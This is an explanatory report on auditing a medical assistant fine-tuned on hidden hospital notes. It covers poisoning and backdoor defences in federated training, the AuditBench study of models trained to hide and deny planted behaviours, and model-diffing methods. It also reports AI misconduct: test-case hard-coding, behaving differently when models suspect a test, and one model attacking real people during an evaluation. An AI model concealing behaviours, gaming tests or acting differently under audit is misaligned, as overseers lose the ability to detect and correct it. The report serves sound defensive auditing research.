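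| Version | Harmful updates detected | Honest updates wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Every training step | 97–100% | 5–18% |
| Final update | 100% | 3–17% |
| Shadow adapter | 99–100% | 0–0.6% |

With three hostile contributors, the shadow version restored the share of safe answers to 77%. It raises the graphics memory a contributor needs from about 21 to 41 gigabytes. Usefulness usually fell only slightly. On a 10-point scale, a model trained with WildChat scored 4.17 with only honest contributors and 4.10 with three hostile ones and the shadow version. But the version that scores every step lowered the score to 3.02.

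These detection rates apply to a kind of harm the developer already had examples of. The probe was trained on other samples from the test datasets, and a hospital's discredited pain protocol might be quite unlike those samples. Tao and colleagues also note that every contributor must start from the same random adapter weights used in training the probe, and that each new base model probably needs a new probe. A hostile contributor could also train its shadow adapter on clean data, unless attestation verified that both adapters were trained on the same examples.

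### Why honest contributors can look hostile

Suppose one of the five hospitals treats only children. For a weight that matters for children's doses, it might send 10 while the others send 0. The assistant would learn something about children from the mean, which is 2, but nothing from the median, which is 0. The median filters out the value from the only hospital with relevant experience, just as it filtered out the saboteur's 48.

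The mathematical guarantees have the same weakness, because most robust rules assume that everyone's data comes from the same distribution. *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Egger and Bitar, 2025) points this out and uses a partial remedy called nearest neighbour mixing, which combines each update with the updates closest to it before applying a rule such as Krum. This brings honest updates closer together, so a hostile one is easier to distinguish.

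Biswas and colleagues measured the harm to honest contributors. They adapted AlignIns, a detector that flags updates whose direction or pattern of signs differs from the rest, to their network, which has no server. It rejected over a third of the honest adapters and missed up to a quarter of the hostile ones. Such a detector is at a disadvantage in this network because each participant could compare only its neighbours' adapters, but a consortium of five hospitals would also offer few comparisons.

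CHORUS tests an adapter by how the model behaves with it. Each recipient shows the model an example in which a request containing an arbitrary word is refused, then makes a similar request. A model with a backdoored adapter tends to copy the refusal much more often than one with a clean adapter, even when the word is not the real trigger. A second test looks for memorised refusal phrases. The recipients pool their results, and in the first test they vote. CHORUS caught every hostile adapter and rejected at most 4.7% of honest ones. It works only for backdoors that cause refusals, but the low false-alarm rate suggests that testing behaviour is fairer to unusual contributors than comparing adapters numerically.

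In a values audit, a false alarm wastes a hospital's work and can also make the assistant more biased. If four of five hospitals use a drug company's template, a filter may exclude the fifth, and the assistant will favour the company's products even more. The developer should therefore respond to an alarm by asking the hospital's safety officer to look at the notes, and should record whose updates it excluded and how often.

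### The conflict with secure aggregation

Almost all these defences require access to each contributor's update, which secure aggregation is designed to hide. Egger and Bitar call protecting privacy and finding attackers contradictory aims, because finding attackers requires comparing the individual contributions that privacy protection hides.

In the earlier example of secure aggregation, three hospitals had true updates of 4, −1 and 3 and sent the masked numbers 9, −4 and 1. The true median is 3. The median of the masked numbers is 1, which is meaningless because it would change with the next set of masks. The server can still compute the mean from the sum, but not a median, a trimmed mean or a cosine similarity.

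The server can still add noise to the sum of the updates. Each contributor could clip its own update before masking it, but a saboteur would skip that step.

Some researchers leave the updates hidden and apply the defence to the finished model. Mastour, Haidar and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks in Homomorphically Encrypted Federated Learning*, look for neurons that are nearly inactive on clean images and unusually active when a trigger is present. They report detecting all poisoned images. The method stops the backdoor from working but cannot identify which contributor planted it.

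### Screening updates that nobody can see

A contributor can commit to its update and supply a zero-knowledge proof that the update's length is at most C and that the masked numbers contain the same update. This makes clipping enforceable under secure aggregation. The proof does not stop a contributor from steadily pushing the model with updates of permitted size, and it cannot show that the data behind an update was clean.

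Another solution is to aggregate inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). The program there can read every update, compute a median or run a filter, and release only the result. In a system like Google's, where the server computes the updates itself, a saboteur can submit poisoned data but not a forged update. The developer must choose the screening rule before the first upload, as with any other check in such a system. People outside the TEE may never learn whose data the program excluded, in which case a wrongly excluded contributor would have no way to object.

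Contributors can also disclose a little about their updates and hide the rest. Egger and Bitar's protocol reveals the distances between updates. If hospitals A, B and C had updates of 4, 20 and 3, the server would learn that A and B are 16 apart, B and C are 17 apart, and A and C are 1 apart, which is enough to single out B. For real updates with millions of entries, the distances do not reveal which weights changed. The contributors calculate the distances by splitting their updates into random-looking shares and exchanging the shares. To withstand b saboteurs and z other contributors who might pool what they see to spy, the protocol needs more than 3b and more than 2(z + b) contributors. Five hospitals could therefore cope with one saboteur and one spy, but two saboteurs and one spy would require seven. The data each contributor sends grows with the square of the number of contributors,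 which is practical for hospitals but not for thousands of phones.

### IndexGuard

Dogani, İşler and Laoutaris (2026), in *INDEXGUARD*, reveal something different: which entries of the adapter changed most, but not by how much or in which direction. Each contributor sends a list of its K most-changed entries. The server calculates the overlap between every two lists,

overlap = |Sᵢ ∩ Sⱼ| / K,

where Sᵢ is contributor i's list, and groups contributors with similar lists. It flags any group, other than the largest, whose members overlap unusually strongly. Everyone else then takes part in ordinary secure aggregation.

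Like FedGraph, this method detects hostile contributors by their agreement with one another. In one test with 30 contributors, pairs of hostile lists shared 28–41% of their entries, pairs of honest lists shared 24–33%, and mixed pairs shared 20–29%. Because these ranges overlap, a single pair is weak evidence, and the method relies on the pattern across the whole group.

The main tests had 30 contributors, six of them hostile, with 5% of each hostile contributor's examples poisoned. On two datasets, the model classified film reviews or news articles, and the trigger caused a wrong label. On two others, the trigger made a chatbot produce toxic replies. IndexGuard classified 98.2–100% of contributors correctly, while a method that flagged nobody would classify 80% correctly. Its AUC for ranking hostile contributors above honest ones was between 0.982 and 1. Dogani and colleagues do not give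 a separate false-alarm rate.

The models' accuracy on ordinary inputs fell from 92.1% to 89.5% on film reviews and from 69.0% to 65.1% on news. Excluding a hostile contributor also discards its clean examples, which were 95% of its data. Screening took less than 0.3% of the time of a training round.

IndexGuard is much weaker when contributors lie about their lists. In the worst case, its accuracy fell to 71% and its AUC to 0.55, barely better than chance (0.5). Attacks that used false lists were less effective, but the trigger still worked 55% of the time after ten rounds. Contributors could prove that their lists are honest, and Dogani and colleagues built a prototype in which a proof takes about four seconds to make and under one second to check. But the prototype handles only 32 private inputs, while the adapters in Chen and colleagues' experiments had 16.8 million entries.

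Accuracy also fell to between 90% and 100% when the hostile contributors used different triggers and so had less in common. The method measures agreement within groups of at least two, so it was not designed to catch a lone saboteur at one of five hospitals.

### A little poison in everybody's data

All the defences so far assume that most contributors have clean data. In 2026, two papers from the same group examined what happens when no contributor is hostile but many have poisoned examples in their data, for instance from a public dataset that they all downloaded.

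Zhao, Hu and Liu gave ten honest contributors question-and-answer data with some poisoned examples, in which a trigger in the question was meant to produce a fixed response. When 2% of each contributor's data was poisoned, the trigger worked over 70% of the time, and at 10% it worked 93–99.5% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary questions changed little. They then varied how many contributors had poisoned data. Krum and FreqFed, a filter that analyses updates by frequency, kept the backdoor out when fewer than half of the contributors were affected, but failed when a majority were. FoundationFL, which adds synthetic updates before taking a robust average, gave weak protection throughout.

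The median example shows why this fails. If poisoned notes add 0.5 to every hospital's number, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 3 become 2.5, 3.5, 3.5, 4.5 and 3.5. The median and the mean both rise by 0.5. No update stands out, and there is no clean majority to compare the updates with.

In *ProtegoFed*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested more defences on 25 honest contributors, each with 10% poisoned data. They used all 16 combinations of four datasets and four kinds of trigger. The table shows how many combinations had a trigger that still worked more than 90% of the time.

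| Defence | Combinations where the backdoor survived, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| None | 13 |
| Median | 12 |
| Trimmed mean | 13 |
| Krum | 12 |
| FreqFed | 13 |
| FoundationFL | 8 |
| ProtegoFed | 0 |

ProtegoFed succeeds because each contributor screens its own examples, instead of updates being screened. Before training, each contributor calculates the gradient that every example produces in the adapter's last layer and groups the examples by gradient. Poisoned examples tend to form their own group. A single contributor often has too little data to tell which group is poisoned, so each one sends the centre of its largest group to the server. The server clusters these centres and sends back the centre of the main cluster as a reference. Each contributor then keeps only the examples in the same group as the reference.

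The screening method found 92–100% of the poisoned examples and reduced the trigger's success rate to zero in all 16 combinations. In the hardest combination, roughly a quarter of the examples it removed were clean. When there was no poison, it lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Screening took about 13 seconds before training began. The method requires contributors to run it honestly, a reasonable assumption when the poisoning harms them too, and it fails if most of the data is poisoned in the same way.

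### How far these tests concern values

Most of these experiments test fixed responses to a trigger (a wrong label, a refusal or a set sentence). They are good evidence about whether screening would detect the marigold backdoor, although several of the methods need more than one saboteur. They are much weaker evidence about whether it would detect a lasting tendency in the assistant's advice.

The harmful answers that Tao and colleagues studied come closest, because they changed the model's behaviour across many requests without any trigger. Chen and colleagues also found a change that didn't need a trigger. Their jailbreak attacks were supposed to work only with one, but under plain averaging the Llama model complied with harmful requests 40–47% of the time without it. FedGraph reduced that to 1% or less, so it removed a general change in behaviour as well as a backdoor. In both cases the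 change was extreme and came from data that a reader would immediately recognise as bad.

None of the tests measured flattery, a preference for one manufacturer's drugs or a habit of hiding uncertainty. If all five hospitals write confident letters that never mention doubt, their updates will be similar, and even ProtegoFed will treat those letters as the normal group. If only one hospital recommends surgery too early, its update may differ from the others no more than a children's hospital's would. A developer who can see individual updates can check more directly by adding each hospital's adapter to the starting model in turn and asking the same few hundred questions about backs, knees and shoulders. CHORUS already does something similar for refusals.

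## Questioning the trained model and reading its internals

Once training ends, the developer can question the assistant without any hospital's permission, whichever arrangement hid the notes. A regulator with a login can do some of this too. But neither has a list of suspicions to test. Reading the notes might have led them to wonder about gardening tips, or about one hospital's enthusiasm for surgery. Without the notes, they must get such ideas from the model.

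### From intended values to tested suspicions

The auditor and the developer first write down what the assistant should do, precisely enough to check whether an answer complies. For example, they can test "uses a drug's generic name unless the doctor asks about a brand", but "gives balanced advice" is too vague. They should also list legitimate preferences, such as favoring a drug that all five hospitals keep in stock, or the auditor may later report them as faults.

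They then need scenarios, most of which should resemble the assistant's real work. Some should lie well outside medicine, because Mukherjee and colleagues found that unsafe medical training also led to unsafe advice about home repairs. An auditor could adapt the pipeline that Sheshadri and colleagues built for AuditBench. In it, a language model proposes test ideas for a suspected behaviour, turns each into an opening message with three to five possible follow-ups, and holds the conversation while posing as an ordinary user. It is instructed not to push so hard that a model without the behaviour would show it too. A classifier then scores from 0 to 10 how strongly the target model showed the behaviour.

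The auditor first asks the model hundreds of different questions, each several times because the model picks its words partly at random. From the answers, the auditor forms suspicions, such as that the model recommends surgery too early. The auditor then tests each suspicion with new questions, because the answers that prompted it are bound to support it, and with controls that change one detail at a time. For example, if the model recommends the first of two drugs in a question, the auditor asks again with the order reversed. If the model switches its recommendation, its fault is choosing whichever drug comes first, not favouring a manufacturer.

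Finally, the auditor puts the same questions to the starting model. Suppose the assistant recommends surgery in 27% of its answers to 300 new questions about backs, knees and shoulders, and the starting model does so in 18%. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.27 × 0.73 / 300 + 0.18 × 0.82 / 300) ≈ 0.034,

so the hospitals' training probably raised the rate by between 2 and 16 percentage points. With only 100 questions, the range would run from below zero to above 20, and the auditor could not rule out that training had changed nothing. Even a clear difference shows only that the model changed. Perhaps the starting model was too reluctant to recommend surgery, and surgeons would have to judge that.

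The more suspicions an auditor tests, the more likely a false alarm becomes. An auditor who tests ten unfounded suspicions, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has a 40% chance of raising at least one false alarm. Requiring enough evidence to reduce the chance for each suspicion to 0.5% lowers the overall chance to about 5%.

### Getting more than a direct answer

The simplest test is to ask the assistant directly, for example whether it favours any manufacturer. Sheshadri and colleagues trained some models on documents describing a behaviour and others on examples of it. Before being trained to deny the behaviour, the models trained on documents often confessed to it, but most of those trained on examples did not do so reliably. The hospitals' notes are examples of medical practice and do not describe the assistant, so its denial would be weak evidence even if nobody had trained it to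 deny anything.

Three other tools rely on the fact that a chat model continues a single text, in which special markers show where each party's turn begins. Anyone who controls that text can do more than send messages.

- With prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the assistant's answer, such as "I usually recommend this company's implants because", and the model has to go on from there. It may give a reason that a direct question would not have brought out, or it may invent one, so the starting model should get the same opening words.
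- To generate a user's turn, the auditor ends the text with the marker that opens one. The model then writes what a user might say, and its imaginary users may resemble the people in its training data.
- For raw text completion, the auditor leaves out the markers altogether and the model continues a bare piece of text, as it would have done before anybody made it into a chatbot.

Sheshadri and colleagues used the single word "Dear" as the prompt for some of their checks on raw completion. A model trained on discharge letters might well respond to that prompt with a discharge letter, including the drug company's template, and might also produce a real patient's details. Shi and colleagues found that models seldom reproduce whole training documents. Even so, one recovered letter could breach the agreement that kept the notes hidden, so a hospital's safety officer should read the completions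 before the auditor does.

Researchers classify all three as black-box tools because they use only the model's outputs. But an ordinary chat window doesn't allow any of them, so the regulator with a login would have to ask the developer for more control over the input.

Petri, an open-source auditing agent, automatically turns short written instructions, called seeds, into conversations of several turns with the target model. A judge model then scores the transcripts. This is useful for finding tendencies that take several turns to appear, such as giving in to a doctor who keeps repeating a mistake. Petri comes with its own seeds, but an auditor of the hospital assistant would want to write new ones about wards, insurers and anxious relatives.

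### Tools that use the model's internals

With the weights, the auditor can also study the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer for every token. A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation a into a small number of recognisable parts:

a ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ,

where b is a constant, each dᵢ is a direction that researchers have tried to label, called a feature, and fᵢ is the feature's strength, which is zero for most features at any one time. If a feature labelled "pharmaceutical marketing" were active whenever a doctor asked about pain relief, the auditor would have a lead. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues used an autoencoder made for the starting model. It might have no feature for something that a model first met in later training, and the same would apply to the hospitals' notes.

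An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions in ordinary language about another model's activations. The auditor gives the oracle an activation, asks what the activation represents, and repeats the question because the answers vary. A simpler tool, the logit lens, applies the audited model's final step to an intermediate layer to see which words that layer would predict.

Steering changes the activations while the model is answering:

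a → a + c·v.

The vector v is the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting texts, such as an honest and a dishonest reply to the same question, and c sets the strength of the steering. The auditor compares the steered answer with the normal one. If c is too large, the answers become incoherent.

### The AuditBench test models

AuditBench is the most systematic test of these tools so far. Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to play a fictional assistant, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of these behaviours would matter in a hospital, such as inventing citations or agreeing with users who are wrong. Others are odder, such as becoming peppier as a conversation goes on or getting defensive about the dignity of inanimate objects.

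They planted each behaviour in two ways. Some models learned from 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which researchers had observed the behaviour. Others learned from 6,000 conversations, half showing the behaviour and half ordinary. Both methods produced LoRA adapters, the format the hospitals use.

The test models then learned to deny their planted behaviours through one of two methods. To produce the training data, an automated attacker drew confessions from a separate language model instructed to act out the behaviour and deny it. Another model rewrote these confessions as harmless replies. In the first method, the test model learned to imitate the rewritten replies. In the second, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), it also learned from the original confessions as examples of what to avoid, which suppressed confessions more effectively. Combining fourteen behaviours with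 two ways of planting them and two ways of concealing them produced 56 models.

The auditor was an AI agent based on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens and then listed ten guesses. A run succeeded if a classifier judged that at least one of the ten described the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues compared 13 configurations (plain chat and 12 others that each added one tool) and ran each one 16 times on every model.

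### Which tools helped

With only plain chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. It reliably found behaviours that appear in ordinary replies, like flattery and self-promotion. Prefilling, user turns and raw completion did no better than plain chat when the agent had to operate them itself. They became the three best tools in "scaffolded" versions, where a helper model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts, runs them all on the target and returns the results in one batch.

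| Tool added to plain chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, scaffolded | 58.0% |
| User turns, scaffolded | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, scaffolded | 51.6% |
| The same three, without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri, with its standard seeds | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The results behind these averages varied widely with how the models were trained. On models that had learned from documents, scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% of runs after the first kind of denial training and 82.6% after KTO. On models that had learned from conversations, the gains were modest after the first kind and largely disappeared after KTO. This last group was the hardest to audit, with an average success rate of 22.2% across tools. Nine of the 12 added tools did worse on it than plain chat, and none beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage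 points.

The hospital assistant is more like the AuditBench models trained on conversations than those trained on documents. The AuditBench documents state the hidden behaviour, whereas no discharge letter will say that the assistant favours surgery. If the fault came from an archive that had not been tampered with, however, nobody would have trained the assistant to deny it. All 56 AuditBench models were trained to deny their hidden behaviour, so AuditBench gives no success rate for that case.

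Petri's result is partly due to its seeds, which mostly concern high-stakes sabotage. Petri helped the agent find one behaviour that tends to need several turns, agreeing with users who are wrong. The agent found this behaviour in 41 of 64 runs with Petri and 17 without. But it found the animal-welfare behaviour in only 37 runs with Petri, compared with 60 without.

Access to the internals helped only modestly, and not on every type of model. On document-trained models with the weaker denial training, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the corresponding conversation-trained models, the rate stayed at about 34%, and on KTO models the white-box tools scored three to four points below plain chat. Activation oracles and steering with a vector derived from prefilled confessions did well, while sparse autoencoders and the logit lens gave little benefit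 overall.

Sparse autoencoders did help in one case, a document-trained model with a bias against AI regulation. Using plain chat, the agent found the bias in one of 16 runs. With the autoencoder, it saw features related to AI governance and criticism of government, asked about AI policy, and succeeded in eight runs. It succeeded in 14 with activation oracles and 15 with scaffolded prefilling. The hospitals' developer should therefore start with the text-based tools. Having the weights still helps, because a developer running the model on its own machines can prefill an answer or leave out a marker.

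### The Contextual Optimism case

In Contextual Optimism, one of the planted behaviours, the model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but behaves normally with everyone else. None of the white-box tools helped find it, and plain chat rarely revealed it, since an auditor has no reason to pose as an employee of one particular company.

The agent used scaffolded user turns to make the model write the user's side of conversations, and the imaginary users claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then asked for feedback while posing as staff of different AI companies and compared the replies, which revealed the favouritism. It succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained model and 14 of 16 on the conversation-trained one. Both models had the weaker denial training.

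In effect, the agent learned who was in the training data by asking the model to imitate them. No other tool in AuditBench comes as close to recovering the content of hidden data from outputs alone. The result on the second model is more surprising, because when Sheshadri and colleagues planted behaviours with conversations, they trained the model only on the assistant's messages. It had no direct practice at writing the users' messages in that stage, yet the users it imagined reflected the ones in the data.

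For the hospital assistant, the auditor could generate a few thousand user turns and letter openings from both the assistant and the starting model, then count which names, products and subjects are more common in the assistant's texts. If an implant that the starting model never mentions turns up in 3% of them, the auditor should ask the assistant about that implant and its competitors. The auditor would still not know whether the archive contained ten letters about the implant or 10,000, or who had written them. The sample may also miss rare subjects, probably including the marigold notes.

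### Why useful evidence often failed to help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent by checking whether the tools' output contained evidence of the planted behaviour. Several tools that did well on this test did not improve the agent's success rate. They call this the tool-to-agent gap.

In two-thirds of the runs that offered raw text completion, the agent never used it. When it could prefill the model's replies, it often chose opening words that the model would probably have written anyway.

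At other times the evidence distracted the agents. Those that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with plain chat, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation. Steering towards honesty was more harmful, because the steered models often confessed to faults they did not have. An auditor who pushed the hospital assistant to "admit" a commercial bias could produce a false confession in the same way.

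In the remaining cases, the agent saw the relevant evidence but drew the wrong conclusion from it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about code and puzzles. For the increasingly peppy model, Petri's summaries described the rising enthusiasm directly, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy.

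Checking a suspicion against the evidence is much easier than coming up with one. In the hospital case, specialists could help come up with suspicions. An orthopaedic surgeon who read 200 sampled answers about knees might notice a departure from normal practice that a general-purpose agent would overlook, and could suggest what to ask the model next.

### A fault that nobody planted

The test models also had an unintended flaw. Sheshadri and colleagues had a language model scan 11,060 transcripts from an early round of audits for behaviour they had not planted. In about a fifth of the transcripts, the model under audit finished its answer and then wrote the user's reply as well. Nearly all of these transcripts came from KTO models.

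The cause was a data bug: an average of 11.2% of the KTO training pairs had a user's message where the assistant's answer should have been. After Sheshadri and colleagues corrected the data and retrained the models, the rate in the worst-affected model fell from 66.3% of responses to 0.6%, and the remaining cases were classifier errors. They then repeated all their experiments with the corrected models.

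Reading outputs was enough to discover this fault, but confirming its cause and fixing the fault required the training data. If the hospital assistant showed the same fault, the developer could guess that one hospital had exported its records in the wrong format and ask all five hospitals to run a count.

The scan also flagged other strange behaviours, but none recurred in more than 1% of attempts when Sheshadri and colleagues resampled the models about 17,000 times. A single odd transcript is weak evidence of a stable tendency, but it is a reason to ask more questions.

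### Limits of the AuditBench results

Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may be easier to audit than models whose faults developed by accident. They trained each model on a single behaviour, and earlier research found that such narrow training leaves small, readable traces in a model. A tendency that the hospital assistant picked up from thousands of unremarkable letters might be more diffuse. The main results also come from one base model and one investigating agent, and a more capable agent might use the tools better.

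Allowing ten guesses per run makes auditing look easier than it would be in practice. A successful run may include nine wrong guesses, and the auditor isn't told which one is right. Ten runs on the hospital assistant could produce up to 100 suspicions, each needing its own questions and controls.

AuditBench also can't directly measure false alarms, because every model in it has a planted behaviour. An agent that must list ten guesses will list ten even if nothing is wrong with the model. The hospitals' developer can roughly measure false alarms by running the same agent on the starting model without telling it which model it is examining. The auditor can't learn anything about the notes from suspicions that appear equally often for both models. Methods that use the starting model's weights or logits, like the two in *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, compare the models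 more directly.

Finding nothing is even weaker evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 auditing game in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. Ordinary questioning is also unlikely to hit on a rare trigger, however many questions an auditor asks.

### Models that suspect a test

Auditing a model by questioning it assumes that the model behaves the same way in the audit as in ordinary use. But the largest recent models often consider whether they are being tested. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of episodes of one test before release.

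A model can consider whether it is being tested without acting on that thought. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) discusses a narrower measurement by Anthropic. An investigator with interpretability tools looked for signs inside the model that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice, and found them in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. As cheema objects, Anthropic gives little indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

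In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks in evaluations and in real use. All six made the right decision less often in evaluations than in comparable real situations, so a test can make a model look worse than it is. Telling the models that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them the evaluation's purpose did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of that purpose moved the success rate in opposite directions.

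A small experiment on a newer model supports the same conclusion. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the blogger peralice put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempted it to cheat. It took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, the same sentence reduced the rate only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The added sentence also hinted at what the benchmark measured, which may be why it had an effect when a bare announcement in OpenAI's study did not.

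Bad behaviour should count against a model even if it believed that nothing was real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated an incident in which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to its task during a cybersecurity test. In reconstructions of the test, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Good behaviour by a model that suspects a test deserves less weight, since the suspicion might be the reason the model behaved well.

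None of these experiments involved a small model fine-tuned on medical notes, and the hospital assistant may be less likely to treat a question as a test. To check, the auditor should write questions like the ones doctors type, with the same abbreviations and missing details, and without revealing what the audit is measuring. The auditor can send some of them twice, once unchanged and once after a sentence that states a purpose, such as checking spelling or checking for commercial bias. If the manufacturer the assistant favours disappears from its answers when the stated purpose is checking for commercial bias, the auditor has found both the preference and a reason to distrust the results that show less bias. With the hospitals' permission, a safety officer could also compare the audit with a sample of real conversations from a pilot, where the assistant was not being audited.

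## Comparing the model with its starting point

The hospitals' developer still has both the starting model and the assistant that training produced. Apart from the effects of chance and the training settings, the hospitals' notes caused every difference between the two. Comparing them is therefore the most direct technical substitute for reading the notes, and it provides evidence that does not depend on how the assistant behaves in an audit.

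Researchers call this technique model diffing. Anthropic compares it to the "diff" tools that let programmers review 50 changed lines instead of a million. Programmers can read those lines, but the change to a single matrix in the assistant may be an adapter of 131,072 numbers. Comparison methods differ mainly in how they turn such numbers into words.

A comparison shows only what changed. If the starting model already recommended surgery too often and the notes did not change that habit, the comparison will not reveal it. The auditor also needs the genuine starting model, since comparing an altered model with itself gives a difference of zero. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (2026) recommends establishing the starting model's identity with a hash signed by its publisher or a hardware-attested record of its history.

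### The Activation Difference Lens

A model fine-tuned on cake recipes carries a trace of baking in its activations even while it processes a weather report. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, use such traces to work out what a model learned from. Their Activation Difference Lens works as follows:

1. Take 10,000 ordinary texts that have nothing to do with the fine-tuning.
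2. Run the starting model and the fine-tuned model on the first five tokens of each text, and record the activations at the middle layer.
3. For each of the five positions, average the difference over all the texts.
4. Translate the average difference into words.
5. Add a multiple of it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answers unrelated requests, and read the answers.

The average in the third step is

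δ̄ⱼ = (1/N) Σₙ [h′ⱼ(xₙ) − hⱼ(xₙ)],

where N is 10,000, xₙ is a text, and hⱼ and h′ⱼ are the starting and fine-tuned models' activations at position j. Averaging cancels most of what is peculiar to each text and leaves what fine-tuning added to all of them.

To translate the average difference into words, Minder and colleagues use the logit lens and a stronger tool called Patchscope. Patchscope gives the model a prompt that repeats each word after an arrow, then inserts the average difference at the end. The model continues the pattern by producing words that match the inserted activation. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks", "options" and "investments". In the fifth step, a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist produced a pitch for high-growth stocks.

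Minder and colleagues tried the lens on 33 test models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had been trained on harmful advice, six had been trained to hide a word in a guessing game, and one had picked up a preference for cats from sequences of numbers. An AI agent received the lens's results and could ask both the starting and the fine-tuned model five questions. It identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an agent that had 50 questions but no lens. It got specific details right for 30%, compared with 1%. With the lens but no questions, the agent identified the broad aim for 82% and the details for 24%.

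The standard for identifying a broad aim was lenient. The agent only had to name baking for a model with false beliefs about baking, and "medicine" would have been enough for a model trained on bad medical advice. An auditor already knows that the hospital assistant learned from medical notes, so only the details would help.

The cat-loving model is more encouraging. A person reading its training data would have seen only numbers, yet the agent identified the preference without asking a question. This is only one model, but it shows that comparison can sometimes reveal a trait that data inspection would miss.

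The starting model did not have to be the immediate predecessor. For two models with false beliefs, Minder and colleagues used the version from before chat training as the starting point, so the difference also included the effects of chat training. The agent did about as well as it had with the immediate predecessor. A regulator who has only an older public version of the developer's model could therefore still try a comparison.

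### Ordinary data hides most of the signal

The lens works because the training sets in these tests are uniform. When every document concerns cake baking, a model can improve its predictions by favouring baking whatever the input. Minder and colleagues checked this by replacing the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lay along δ̄ⱼ with the starting model's values. All three models they tested became worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two became better at predicting ordinary text. They conclude that the trace is probably a form of overfitting.

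They then mixed ordinary web text into sets of 40,000 fine-tuning documents. Adding just 4,000 web texts substantially weakened the trace, and in one Llama model it disappeared. With equal amounts of both, no agent averaged a grade above 2 out of 5. The Llama model also absorbed less of the false information with mixed data, but the drop was much smaller in the other two models. Those two still held many of the false beliefs, even though the lens had largely stopped revealing them. Ordinary chat training, which covers a wide range of subjects, left little or no detectable trace.

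This is a serious objection to using the lens on hidden data, which is seldom so uniform. The 100,000 hospital notes cover hundreds of conditions but share a clinical writing style, so the lens would probably return "patient" and "discharge". If 100 notes recommend the discredited pain protocol, the other notes outnumber them 999 to 1, and the lens already failed at a ratio of 1 to 1.

Averaging over contributors probably has a similar effect. If five hospitals have equal numbers of notes, each contributes a fifth of every average, so averaging dilutes a habit found at only one hospital more than the most mixed training set diluted the false facts. This is an inference, because averaging weights differs from mixing examples and nobody appears to have tested the lens on a federated model. A habit that all five hospitals share should be diluted much less.

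A better control might recover some of the lost detail. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports that unrelated, clean fine-tunes of the same model largely agree on which tokens look most affected, with a correlation of 0.78. It therefore measures each token against a group of clean fine-tunes. The hospitals' developer could fine-tune three copies of the starting model on public clinical text to serve as controls:

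| Word | Scores in the three controls | Score in the assistant | Standard deviations above the controls' mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| "patient" | 38, 40, 42 | 41 | 0.5 |
| Name of an implant | 1, 2, 3 | 12 | 10 |

In this invented example, "patient" scores higher in the assistant than the implant's name does, but only the name's score is unusual. Three controls give only a rough estimate of normal variation, so the developer would want more if possible.

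### Diff Mining

The lens needs access to both models' activations. Kocher, West and colleagues instead compare logits, the scores that a model gives every possible next token before turning them into probabilities. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, calculate for each token v in a context x

Δᵥ(x) = ℓ′ᵥ(x) − ℓᵥ(x),

where ℓ and ℓ′ are the starting and fine-tuned models' logits. With the recommended settings, they do this at the first 30 positions of 1,000 ordinary texts. At each of these 30,000 positions they note the 100 tokens whose logits rose most, then count how often every token made the list. The tokens with the highest counts form the result.

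Diff Mining counts a rise in a word's probability even if the word remains too unlikely to appear in an answer. This may be why it works better than the lens on mixed data. Kocher and colleagues compared the two methods on models fine-tuned to hold false beliefs about baking, with up to two web texts mixed in for every fine-tuning document. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens at every ratio, and an agent given those tokens also did better. But all the models were versions of one small Qwen model trained on one topic.

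A harder test used an open copy of the model from Marks and colleagues' auditing game. That model had learned 52 supposed grading errors and then learned to hide them. Diff Mining returned tokens related to at least a third of the 52, including "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language) and "atomic". The team that failed in the original game had no starting model to compare, but with a list like this it would have known what to ask about.

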